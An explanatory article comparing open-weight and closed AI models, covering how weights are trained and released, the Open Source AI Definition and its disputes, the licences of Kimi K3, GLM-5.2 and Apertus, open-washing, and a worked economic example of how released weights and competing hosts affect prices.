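# Open-Weight and Closed AI Models: Does Releasing the Weights Change a Model's Impact?

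## What does releasing a model's weights mean?

An artificial-intelligence model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training and together determine the model's output. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, whatever else they withhold. Others keep the weights on their own computers, or those of chosen partners, and let customers use the model only as a service, which makes it closed.

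Companies, researchers and governments have argued for years over whether to release models' weights because the decision may greatly affect who uses the best models and at what price, who profits, who can build on them, and how much harm a malicious person can do. But releasing the weights may also make little difference, because a model's capability may determine most of these outcomes whether or not anyone can download it. To judge between these views, we need to know what a person with the weights has that a paying customer doesn't.

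### Training once, running many times

These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the developer shows the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly after each mistake to improve the network's performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the resulting model useful, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

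After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Running the model, called inference, means passing a user's text through the weights to compute a reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. The developer pays for training once, while whoever runs the model pays for chips and electricity with every request. Someone who downloads the weights therefore avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model.

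People other than the original developer can also resume training later. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change its behaviour or fit it to a task. It starts from the existing weights and needs far fewer resources than the original training. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

### An API and a file

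Programs usually access a closed model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The customer sends text, gets text back and pays by the token. The developer normally combines the model with other software, such as filters and web search, and can quickly change any of this.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example of an open-weight model. Moonshot opened it to customers on 16 July 2026, charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Kimi, 2026), and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here can be treated as weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits, or half a byte, each, and 2.8 trillion half-bytes make 1.4 terabytes.

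A file of that size fits on a hard disk that anyone can buy, but running the model is harder because the chips need the weights in fast memory. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts, of which 16 work on any given token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves computation but little memory, since the next token may use different experts. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a free program for running models, says that K3 barely fits in a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips.

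Few organisations own such machines, so most people who use an open-weight model of this size go through a host, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many models. Most of them charged the same price as Moonshot. A customer of one of these hosts is in much the same position as a customer of a closed model, because the text still goes to someone else's computer. But the customer can choose between several hosts, and could in principle buy a machine and run the model on it.

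Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run the larger ones. These models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*), and the smallest work on a phone.

### The range of release choices

Between total secrecy and the publication of everything there are several stopping places. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven.

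| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Fine-tune a version on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
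| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study how the developer made the model and use it within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

The last example comes from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the Olmo family. Some releases fall between levels. Nvidia, for instance, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

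The most important step here is from the fourth row of the table to the fifth. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that after this step, the developer can no longer update the safety filters on copies that others hold, watch how people use those copies, cut off a customer or shut the copies down. The steps further down the table matter for other purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data, but the weights alone are enough to repurpose it.

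### Five properties of downloadable weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what changes when a developer releases a model's weights. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that promote openness, including Hugging Face and Mozilla, but its list of properties is not partisan, since Zhang, whose concern is misuse, adopts it unchanged.

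Releasing a model's weights broadens access to it. A developer may try to limit who gets the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce, as Meta found when its first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. The remaining barriers are practical, mainly expertise and computing power. Release also lets users customise the model. They can fine-tune it, prune parts of it, or store its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. They can also train it to stop refusing requests. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but with more restrictions and usually at a higher price.

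Hospitals and banks tend to care about the third, local use, because they can run the model on their own hardware without sending confidential data to anyone.

A developer cannot recall a model once it has released the weights. Download sites can delete their copies, but users keep the ones they have already downloaded and can share them. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) recounts that Anthropic temporarily disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after a US export-control order of 12 June 2026. If Anthropic had published the weights of those models, it could not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

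Finally, the developer cannot monitor or moderate use by default. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between models run on the user's own machine, on rented general-purpose computers, and with a dedicated host. This default applies to all three, but a dedicated host knows which models its customers are using, and the developer might arrange some monitoring with it.

No open-weight model can be recalled once its weights are released. The other properties are matters of degree, and they weaken as models get larger. An organisation with a rack of servers can customise K3 and run it privately, but everyone else is limited to the customisation and privacy that hosting companies sell. Much of K3's use therefore passes through companies that could monitor it, although someone who wants to avoid monitoring can always rent chips and run the model themselves.

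### Who releases and who withholds

By December 2026 nearly every large developer publishes the weights of something. They differ over their strongest models.

Chinese laboratories go furthest in releasing weights. Moonshot released the weights of K3, which it described at launch as its most capable model, and Amazon (2026) also lists the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as open-weight. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, with its Qwen models, have both made many releases. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without two American releases in October, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. It is uncertain whether the Chinese government will keep allowing these releases. By early July, it had met with leading firms about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced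 models, including unreleased ones. Moonshot released K3's weights less than three weeks after the news report of those meetings.

The French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October, before its weights were available, and by 1 December Amazon was listing it as open-weight. Amazon released its own model, Ergo, on 1 December. Nvidia published Nemotron, and in September it paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the site from which most people download models.

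Meta, OpenAI and Google release the weights of some models and keep others closed. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, days after unveiling a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Lambert's timeline of key releases up to October 2026 has no later entry from OpenAI, and the GPT-6 family that the company introduced this autumn is available only as a service. Google releases the weights of Gemma 4 but not Gemini. Anthropic releases no weights and sells Claude only as a service.

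An open letter of July 2026 defending open weights split the American companies along similar lines. Constantin reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Meta still withheld Muse Wonder three months later, so the letter is a poor guide to what a company will do with its best model. At the start of September, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

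### Comparing like with like

"Impact" covers both competitive and societal effects, and a release can change one without the other. Competitive impact is the effect on market shares, prices, profits and the entry of new firms in the AI market. Societal impact is the effect on who has access to the technology, who depends on whom for it, how far power concentrates in a few hands, and what harm people suffer. For example, a release could halve prices without changing the amount of harm, or it could attract very few customers but still give one dangerous person the means to hurt others.

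For both kinds, comparing open-weight and closed models as groups is misleading. The strongest models are closed, so the comparison mixes the effect of releasing the weights with the effect of the model's strength. If businesses spend more on GPT-6 than on Kimi K3, the reason may be that OpenAI withholds the weights, or that GPT-6 is better. Kapoor and colleagues don't include strength among the five properties. They treat it separately, as something that makes any model, open or closed, both more useful and more dangerous.

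The effect of releasing a model's weights is the difference between what would happen if its developer published them and what would happen if the developer kept them private, with the model equally capable in both cases.

Nobody can observe both outcomes, but some cases come close. For eleven days in July, K3 was available only from Moonshot, which then released the weights to everyone. Comparing the two periods doesn't fully isolate the effect of the release, because Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July and customers and rivals could plan accordingly. Muse Spark Open also comes close, but Meta changed the model slightly for release. It added extra safety training, and Lambert thinks the open model is most likely a retrained version of the closed Muse Spark 1.2, about one point weaker on the same index.

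*AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can download Ergo or use it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service. On Bedrock, it produces more than 400 tokens a second, and up to 2,200 in a preview that runs on Amazon's own new chips. Because the service can differ even when the weights are the same, a seller can still compete on the service around a model when the model's strength is held fixed.

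## Is an open-weight model open source?

Most open-weight models don't meet the standard definition of open source, because their developers release the weights but withhold much of what went into training them. Companies, journalists and politicians often call any downloadable model open source anyway. The distinction matters for judging impact because people expect openness in AI to bring the benefits it brought in software, and some of those benefits require more than the weights.

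Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read. Another program usually translates it into machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly follow. If a company sells only the machine code, its customers can run the program but can't easily find out how it works or change it. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it.

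The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the usual definition of open-source software. One of the definition's ten points requires the source code to be in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, so deliberately garbled code doesn't qualify.

### The definition of October 2024

A language model has no obvious equivalent of source code, because training produces its weights and people don't edit them by hand to change the model. In late October 2024, after a long public consultation, OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It keeps the same four freedoms, including the freedom to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and specifies what a developer must release so that people can exercise them.

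The developer must release the weights and any other parameters on terms that OSI approves. It must also release the complete code for training and running the system, including the programs that processed and filtered the data. And it must describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get whatever is public or for sale. Under this definition, a developer who publishes weights without the code and the data description can't call them "open source weights".

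The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on. They must say where to find data that others can only inspect, such as public web pages, and data that others can buy. They need only describe data that nobody may share, such as patient records, but the description must be detailed enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The definition itself is less strict about the first class, because it calls for a list of the publicly available data but doesn't clearly require developers to share the data.

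While drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, restrictive terms or both.

### The dispute over the training data

Critics' main objection was that a model can qualify even if its developer withholds some of the training data. OSI gives two main reasons for allowing this. First, developers can often legally train on data that copyright or privacy rules bar them from redistributing, so a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude most medical AI. Second, people who modify a trained model don't usually start from its training data. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for OSI concluded that the code for training and data processing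 mattered more than the data for making changes.

Kuhn (2024) replied in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that OSI's use of the term now differs significantly from what most advocates of software freedom mean by it. Kuhn is a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects. A contributor to OSI's forum attacked one of the defenders' analogies, that a free model may depend on private data just as free programs may depend on proprietary system libraries. In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, the contributor argues that anyone can run a free text editor on a Mac and check what it does, whereas the training data shape everything a model produces.

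Developers of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system with strict rules about what counts as free, considered the same issue. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records a proposal that models released without their original training data or training program should fail those rules, even under a free licence. Eight developers seconded it, but its proposer later withdrew it.

The two sides disagree mainly about what source code is for. If its purpose is to let people change a program, OSI has a good case, because people change models every day without the original data. But source code also lets people find out how a program was built, and a description of the data is less useful for that because outsiders have to trust that it is true and complete.

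The other consideration is whether requiring open data is practical. In *Training data access*, another thread on the forum, a participant predicted that this requirement would leave few open-source models beyond toys and research projects, because nobody could train a good one entirely on freely licensed material. Later releases partly contradict this. The Swiss model Apertus has up to 70 billion parameters, and its developers publish the training data, but they used publicly available texts, not only freely licensed ones. They also don't claim that it competes with the most capable models of the day.

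The dispute hardly matters for the best-known open-weight models, because they fail even OSI's more lenient test. In August 2026 Mozilla, which has endorsed OSI's definition, checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information OSI asks for. That finding doesn't extend to every downloadable model. Some are fully open, and Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing weights, data and training code.

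### Three releases and their licences

Three models from the summer of 2026 show how far licences and published materials can vary.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Zhipu AI | Moonshot AI | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre |
| Parameters | 744 billion | 2.8 trillion | 8 or 70 billion |
| Licence | MIT | Moonshot's own | Apache 2.0, with a separate use policy |
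| Main conditions | Keep the copyright and permission notice | Large hosts need an agreement, and large products must show the model's name | Accept the use policy and give contact details before downloading |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Published |

Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June, according to Nvidia. The model's page, *GLM-5.2*, carries the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as copies keep the copyright and licence notice. But a permissive licence covers only what the developer has chosen to publish, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and the methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. For the earlier GLM-5, Zhipu gives the amount of pre-training data, 28.5 trillion tokens, but that is far too little information for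 anyone to rebuild the model.

The K3 licence, which Kimi publishes with the weights, starts with a similar grant of rights and then adds two conditions for larger businesses. The first covers companies that offer "Model as a Service", defined as giving "a third party access to language model inference or fine-tuning" with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million "in total over any consecutive 12 months", the company must "enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 or anything derived from it "for any commercial purpose". The threshold counts all revenue, not just revenue from K3, so it applies to nearly every established cloud provider.

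The second condition requires commercial products with "more than 100 million monthly active users" or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently on the user interface.

Neither condition applies to a company's internal use, or to anyone who reaches K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". A product with the model built into particular features doesn't count as Model as a Service, and neither does a gateway that only relays requests. So a bank with billions in revenue can run K3 for its own staff without permission, while a cloud company with $25 million a year needs Moonshot's agreement before it can sell access. This lets Moonshot keep some control over the hosts that compete with it.

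K3 would therefore fail OSI's definition even if Moonshot published all the data, because some users have to ask permission. The terms have also tightened since July 2025, when, as Willison points out, the licence for Kimi K2 added only the display requirement to the MIT text. Even that requirement caused confusion. In a message to OSI's mailing list titled *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether cleaning a dataset with Kimi and then training another model on it would count as using Kimi for a product. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, requires anyone who distributes a model improved with its materials to put "MiniMax" at the start of that model's name.

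People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company may have fewer rights than people who download the weights. In its terms, the data company Databricks calls the Kimi models on its platform "proprietary" and forbids customers from using the models or their output to build competing models.

Apertus comes much closer to open source. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announces the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* found that the first version came with documented data, training code and weights from many stages of training. However, users who download the model from the developers' page must accept a use policy. One clause makes them cover the two universities against claims arising from their use of the model, which a contributor to *Apertus*, a discussion on OSI's forum, thought might be an extra restriction.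 According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the technical report and intermediate checkpoints for the new version were to follow weeks after the weights. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an outside evaluation of the training-data summary, notes that the summary mentions web crawlers without explaining how the developers used them.

The American institute Ai2 goes at least as far. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of every stage of development, including every checkpoint and data point, for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

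### Are weights anything like source code?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that the benefits of open source carry over to AI at all. In a podcast interview of 30 July 2025, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said that people can read a program's source code but can't see inside a model in the same way, even when they have its weights. He also said that much of the value of open source comes from many people's contributions to one program adding up, and that this "doesn't quite work in the same way" for models. He also called openness a "red herring" in competition, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

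Anthropic sells only closed models, so Amodei has an interest in this conclusion. But some people who want open AI agree with much of the reasoning. Stasenko (2026), who founded the language-model company Pleias, writes in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* that open-source AI does not exist in the sense that open-source software does. On this view, open-source software worked because programmers needed only a laptop to produce it, and they owned one. Capable open-weight models come from organisations that can pay for training, and everyone else depends on the licence those organisations choose. The change from K2's terms to K3's illustrates the risk, although people who already hold K2 keep the rights that came with it.

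Amodei's first reason is largely right. A programmer can open the source code of a web browser, find the lines that handle passwords, and read what they do. A file of weights contains billions of unlabeled numbers, none of which corresponds on its own to a fact or a rule. Publishing the data and code doesn't solve this, because researchers can know every document that went into Olmo 3 and still be unable to explain a particular answer.

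However, the weights allow a kind of study that has no close equivalent for machine code alone. As a model processes text, each layer of the network computes intermediate numbers, called activations. A researcher with the weights can record them, look for patterns that go with a particular concept, and change them to see how the reply changes, a technique called steering. This kind of study takes expertise and gives partial answers, but a person who can only send text and read replies can't do it. Amodei said that Anthropic was looking into ways for customers to examine activations too, and that cloud services increasingly offered fine-tuning. A closed developer could therefore supply many of the same tools, though it would decide which ones and could withdraw them.

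People can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which requires neither the original data nor an understanding of individual weights. Zhipu's code page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists two free software frameworks for fine-tuning its models, one of which Zhipu's own team uses.

Compressing a model is even simpler. Zhipu offers GLM-5.2 with 16 bits per parameter and in an 8-bit version half the size. Anyone with the larger file could make a smaller one, usually with some loss of accuracy.

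Outsiders can also change a model's structure. Apertus 1.5 accepts images and sound, and when it came out, the standard software for running models didn't yet support that design. *Apertus 1.5 8B* is a text-only conversion made to work with common tools, including several for personal computers.

Machine code is therefore a poor comparison for weights. People can run and copy both, but they can adapt weights far more easily. This is the strongest argument for OSI's view that training data are not simply a model's source code.

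Amodei's second reason, that contributions don't add up, holds for the weights themselves. In open-source software, a contributor rewrites a few lines, the maintainers check them, and the improvement becomes part of the program that everybody uses. Thousands of such changes can coexist because each affects a known part. Fine-tuning, however, can shift weights throughout the network, so if one group improves a model's Swahili and another its chemistry, nobody can combine the two changes and be sure that both improvements will survive. Methods for merging models sometimes work, but much less reliably than combining code. Fine-tuned models therefore tend to multiply as separate branches. The original developer doesn't have to incorporate any of their changes, and may train a successor instead.

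But contributions do accumulate around the weights. Programs such as vLLM are ordinary open-source software that anyone can help improve. Methods also pass between companies. Zhipu built GLM-5 with a technique from its rival DeepSeek that reduces the computation needed for long texts, and modified it for GLM-5.2. Publishing weights encourages this because people need to know a model's architecture to run it, whereas a closed developer can keep the architecture secret. But DeepSeek could have shared the technique in a paper without releasing any weights, so the release was only partly responsible.

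The cost of computing remains a larger obstacle to collaboration than any of this. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei now thinks open-weight models spread power a little but mostly shift it to whoever has the most chips. Stasenko's point about laptops supports the same conclusion. A volunteer can fix a browser at home but can't retrain K3 there, even with all of its data and code.

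### What the weights alone don't allow

Outsiders can't rebuild a model without its data and training code, so they can't find out which steps made it good or repeat the training with one part changed. A well-funded laboratory that had both could build a similar model, though probably not an identical one. Even a model's original creators find training hard to repeat reliably, according to OSI.

Outsiders also can't properly check what a model was trained on. They can sometimes get it to reproduce a passage, which is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but if it doesn't, that proves little. This makes test scores harder to trust. *OLMo* (2024) mentions that questions from MMLU, a common test for language models, were in the training data of Llama 2. The public knows this because Meta's researchers reported it. For the first OLMo models, Ai2 published the full pre-training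 data, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints and tools that show which data the model was trained on at each step. A researcher can search the data for a test question, or compare checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on a certain text.

Political bias raises the same difficulty. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, asked the Kimi app about the Tiananmen Square protest of 1989, and K3 declined to answer. Jasser also asked it to build an educational app about major protests in history, and the result covered England, India, the Arab Spring and Black Lives Matter but nothing from China. Jasser ran each test once. Both used the company's app, before the weights were available, so a filter in the app may explain the refusal.

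A user with the weights could settle that question by running K3 without the app. If the model still left out the protests, the user would have to work out whether the training data never included the events, filtering removed them, or later training suppressed them. The remedy depends on the cause. Fine-tuning may remove a learned refusal, but it can't recover history the model never learned, although a user could add some of it with new examples.

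Outsiders also cannot remove something from the data and retrain the model. Apertus's developers plan to handle requests to delete personal data by updating their filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. Users of GLM-5.2 can add their own filters, but only Zhipu can change the original model's training data.

### Open-washing and the value of the label

Open-washing is critics' term for presenting something as more open than it is. Wikipedia's article *Openwashing* credits the term to the internet scholar Michelle Thorne, who used it in 2009 to describe a marketing campaign for Berlin. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging company Signal, and colleagues accused AI companies of open-washing in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They count a system as truly open only if others can inspect, reuse and extend it,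 which requires access to the training data as well as the weights.

The European Open Source AI Index objects to Meta's marketing of Llama as "open source" on similar grounds, since Meta published little of it except the weights. Because openness comes in degrees, the index scores models separately on fourteen criteria, such as data, code, documentation and licences. In late August 2026 its top-ranked models were YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo, none of which is among the most capable models available.

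The charge fits some companies better than others. Jasser applies it to descriptions of K3 as open source, but Willison observes that Moonshot itself consistently writes "open weight". Zhipu, by contrast, calls GLM-5.2 "the strongest open-source model" on standard coding tests. GLM-5.2's licence would qualify as open source for ordinary software, but the model does not meet OSI's definition of open-source AI because Zhipu has not disclosed the model's data.

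Companies have good reasons to want their models called open source. The label carries the reputation open-source software has earned over decades, and it attracts developers who may build tools for the model and recommend it at work. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) found that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had an OSI-approved licence, and took this as a sign that developers want to meet the community's expectations. A familiar licence also saves customers money, because their lawyers already know what it permits, whereas they have to read a licence like K3's clause by clause. Governments have also begun to attach consequences to the term, as in the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from part of its requirements.

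OSI can do little about misuse of the term. It approves licences but has said that it won't review individual AI systems, so there is no official list of models that meet its definition. Mitchell (2024), in *OSI AI*, also doubts that OSI has the authority to settle what the term means. Mitchell cites the public quarrel over training data and the fact that OSI calls its definition the industry's "first", which leaves room for others. A developer that calls an open-weight model open source therefore risks criticism more than any formal penalty, unless a law or contract sets its own definition.

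## Why might a model's strength matter more than its release?

Amodei's "red herring" remark is the best-known statement of the view that openness makes little difference to competition. He made it in a July 2025 interview on the *Big Technology Podcast*, when the host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked about the risk that customers might replace Anthropic's model in their products with an open one if open models became good enough. Amodei replied that when a new model comes out, he doesn't care whether it is open, only whether it is better than Anthropic's "at the things that matter". In The Singju Post's transcript, he says, "I don't think it mattered that DeepSeek is open source", referring to the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed investors that January.

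Amodei gave the same answer in 2025 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said that a strong model that is good at what Anthropic does is bad for Anthropic, "whether it's an open weights model or not".

Fortune (2025) explained Amodei's remark by saying that models are opaque, which makes weights unlike source code. But a customer can save money with a cheap model even if nobody understands how it works, so opacity doesn't tell us how releasing weights affects competition. Amodei's argument about competition was a separate one, based on hosting.

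### The argument from hosting

Most customers have to use a large model through a host, even if its weights are public, and hosting costs money. When Kantrowitz suggested that an open model is free and cheap to run, Amodei answered, "It's not free." A company has to run the model and make it fast. Since customers pay for hosting either way, they will compare the models' results and have little reason to care whether they can also download the weights. On Cheeky Pint, Amodei also questioned how much value the weights add beyond what customers get from a "thick API", meaning one that offers tools such as fine-tuning.

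Open and closed models may still differ in price, even though the point about hosting is right for models as large as Kimi K3. The price of a closed model covers the cost of running it plus whatever the developer can charge on top. Amodei told Collison that once someone hosts an open model, "you're back to the margin or some portion of the margin", but that margin goes to the host, and other hosts can offer the same model for less.

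The argument is strongest where better results are worth a lot of money. Amodei told Collison that a pharmaceutical company will often value a model about ten times as highly if it improves from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student. A discount on a weaker model matters little by comparison. He also said that many models seem good at coding without being good in the way users need. Strength here means usefulness for a particular buyer's work, which test scores measure only roughly.

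However, many buyers don't need the best model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people use much less capable models for translation and role-play. Price matters more when a stronger model would improve the result only a little.

### A strong reading and a weak one

The "red herring" claim has two possible readings. On the broader reading, release makes no competitive difference, so a model of a given strength affects its rivals equally whether it is open or closed. On the narrower reading, a weak model has little effect, open or not. Someone can accept the narrower reading and still think that release matters a great deal once a model is good enough.

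In 2025 Amodei came close to the strong reading, telling Collison that there was "not a huge difference between the two". He conceded more in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, writing that open weights "strengthen competition at least for some use cases" and give customers greater control. He was responding to that month's open letter defending open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but did so within days, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

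In the same statement, Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition. This fits even the strong reading, because a ban would remove capable rivals from the American market, and their capability alone could explain the benefit to American companies. But his remark about strengthening competition conflicts with that reading, because he credits the open weights themselves.

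### A worked example

Suppose a buyer values a year's use of the best closed model at 12 and pays 5 for it, which leaves a surplus of 7. If another company offers a weaker closed model at a price of 4, the buyer will switch only if they value it above 11, because only then would their surplus exceed 7.

Now suppose the second company releases the weights, and competing hosts sell the same model for 1.2. The buyer will switch if the model is worth more than 8.2.

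| Buyer's value for the weaker model | Surplus if it is closed and costs 4 | Surplus if it is open and costs 1.2 | Does the buyer switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 5.8 | No, in either case |
| 9 | 5 | 7.8 | Only if the weights are released |
| 11.5 | 7.5 | 10.3 | Yes, in either case |

Strength determines whether a model can compete at all, and release lowers the strength it needs. The required value falls by 2.8, the same amount as the price. The first row illustrates the weak reading. The strong reading is true only if there are no cases like the middle row, and that would require release to leave the price unchanged and add nothing to the model's value.

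Improvements in the best closed model can cancel this advantage. If the buyer comes to value that model at 15 and its price stays at 5, the open model has to be worth more than 11.2 for the buyer to choose it. An open model worth 9 is then too weak again, even at the lower price.

Switching costs have a similar effect. If testing the new model and rebuilding software around it costs the buyer 1, the open model in the original example has to be worth more than 9.2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that such costs slow the move to open models but don't prevent it when the price difference is large enough.

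### How far rival hosts lower the price

The example depends on the price falling from 4 to 1.2. A closed developer decides who may sell its model and on what terms. If it releases the weights under a permissive licence, any company with enough chips can sell the same model. Hosts that charge far more than their running costs can then be undercut by others. Demirer and colleagues describe this pressure on the prices of open models, some of which hosts offer free, while the prices of closed models tend to be higher and steadier. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and some models were available from more than 20 of them.

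Demirer and colleagues also found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, and the 2026 version of the paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, repeats that figure. It does not measure the effect of release on prices, because the comparison is between different models. The open ones may be cheaper to run, or worse in ways the tests miss. Despite the discount, open models consistently accounted for less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, which suggests that buyers saw differences that the scores did not capture.

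Competition between hosts is also imperfect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares hosts running the same model on the same task and finds that prices differ by a factor of up to 8.8 and delays by a factor of up to 68. More expensive hosts tended to be faster but weren't reliably more accurate. On harder tasks, accuracy could differ by tens of percentage points between hosts of the same model, so the cheapest host may not provide an equivalent service.

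Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts its price for a model by 1%, use of that model through that host rises by only a little more than 1% in the short run. If buyers saw hosts as interchangeable, the increase would be much larger.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts list similar prices for popular models but serve them at different speeds. Competition may have pushed these hosts towards similar costs, or they may be copying the developer's price, as most hosts of K3 appeared to do on the day its weights came out.

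Licences can weaken the competition too. K3's licence, for example, requires large hosts to sign agreements with Moonshot, which could ask for a share of their revenue. If such fees kept the price in the example at 2.5 instead of 1.2, the buyer who valued the open model at 9 would not switch, because it would have to be worth more than 9.5.

### Could a closed seller charge the same low price?

The company with the weaker model could keep the weights private and still charge 1.2. Running the model costs the same whether or not anyone else can download it, and the buyer would get the same surplus of 7.8. On this objection, the benefit comes entirely from the low price, and releasing the weights is only one way to reach that price.

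A closed seller can raise its price after a buyer has adopted its model. Suppose the buyer values the model at 9, pays 1.2 for the first year and builds it into several products. Going back to the best closed model would now cost 3 in new work, which would reduce the buyer's surplus from that option from 7 to 4. The seller can therefore raise its price to 5 before the buyer would gain by leaving. A careful buyer will foresee this and may not adopt the model at all.

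If the weights are public, a host that raised its price to 5 would lose the buyer to another host of the same model. The buyer's prompts, tests and fine-tuning data would still work with little change. By releasing the weights, the developer has in effect made an irrevocable promise about future prices.

The promise is valuable because a closed seller has good reason to raise the price. In the July 2025 interview, Amodei described a hypothetical model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year, while the company spends $1 billion training its successor. A price that covers only running costs wouldn't cover the training of either model. A company might charge that little for a while to win customers, but it would need money from elsewhere to continue.

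The promise covers only the released version, and the developer can keep the next one closed. Hosts can stop offering an old model, or all raise their prices if chips become scarce. A closed seller can offer some of the same protection through a long fixed-price contract, but the contract expires and the buyer still depends on one supplier.

### Adapting the model and threatening to leave

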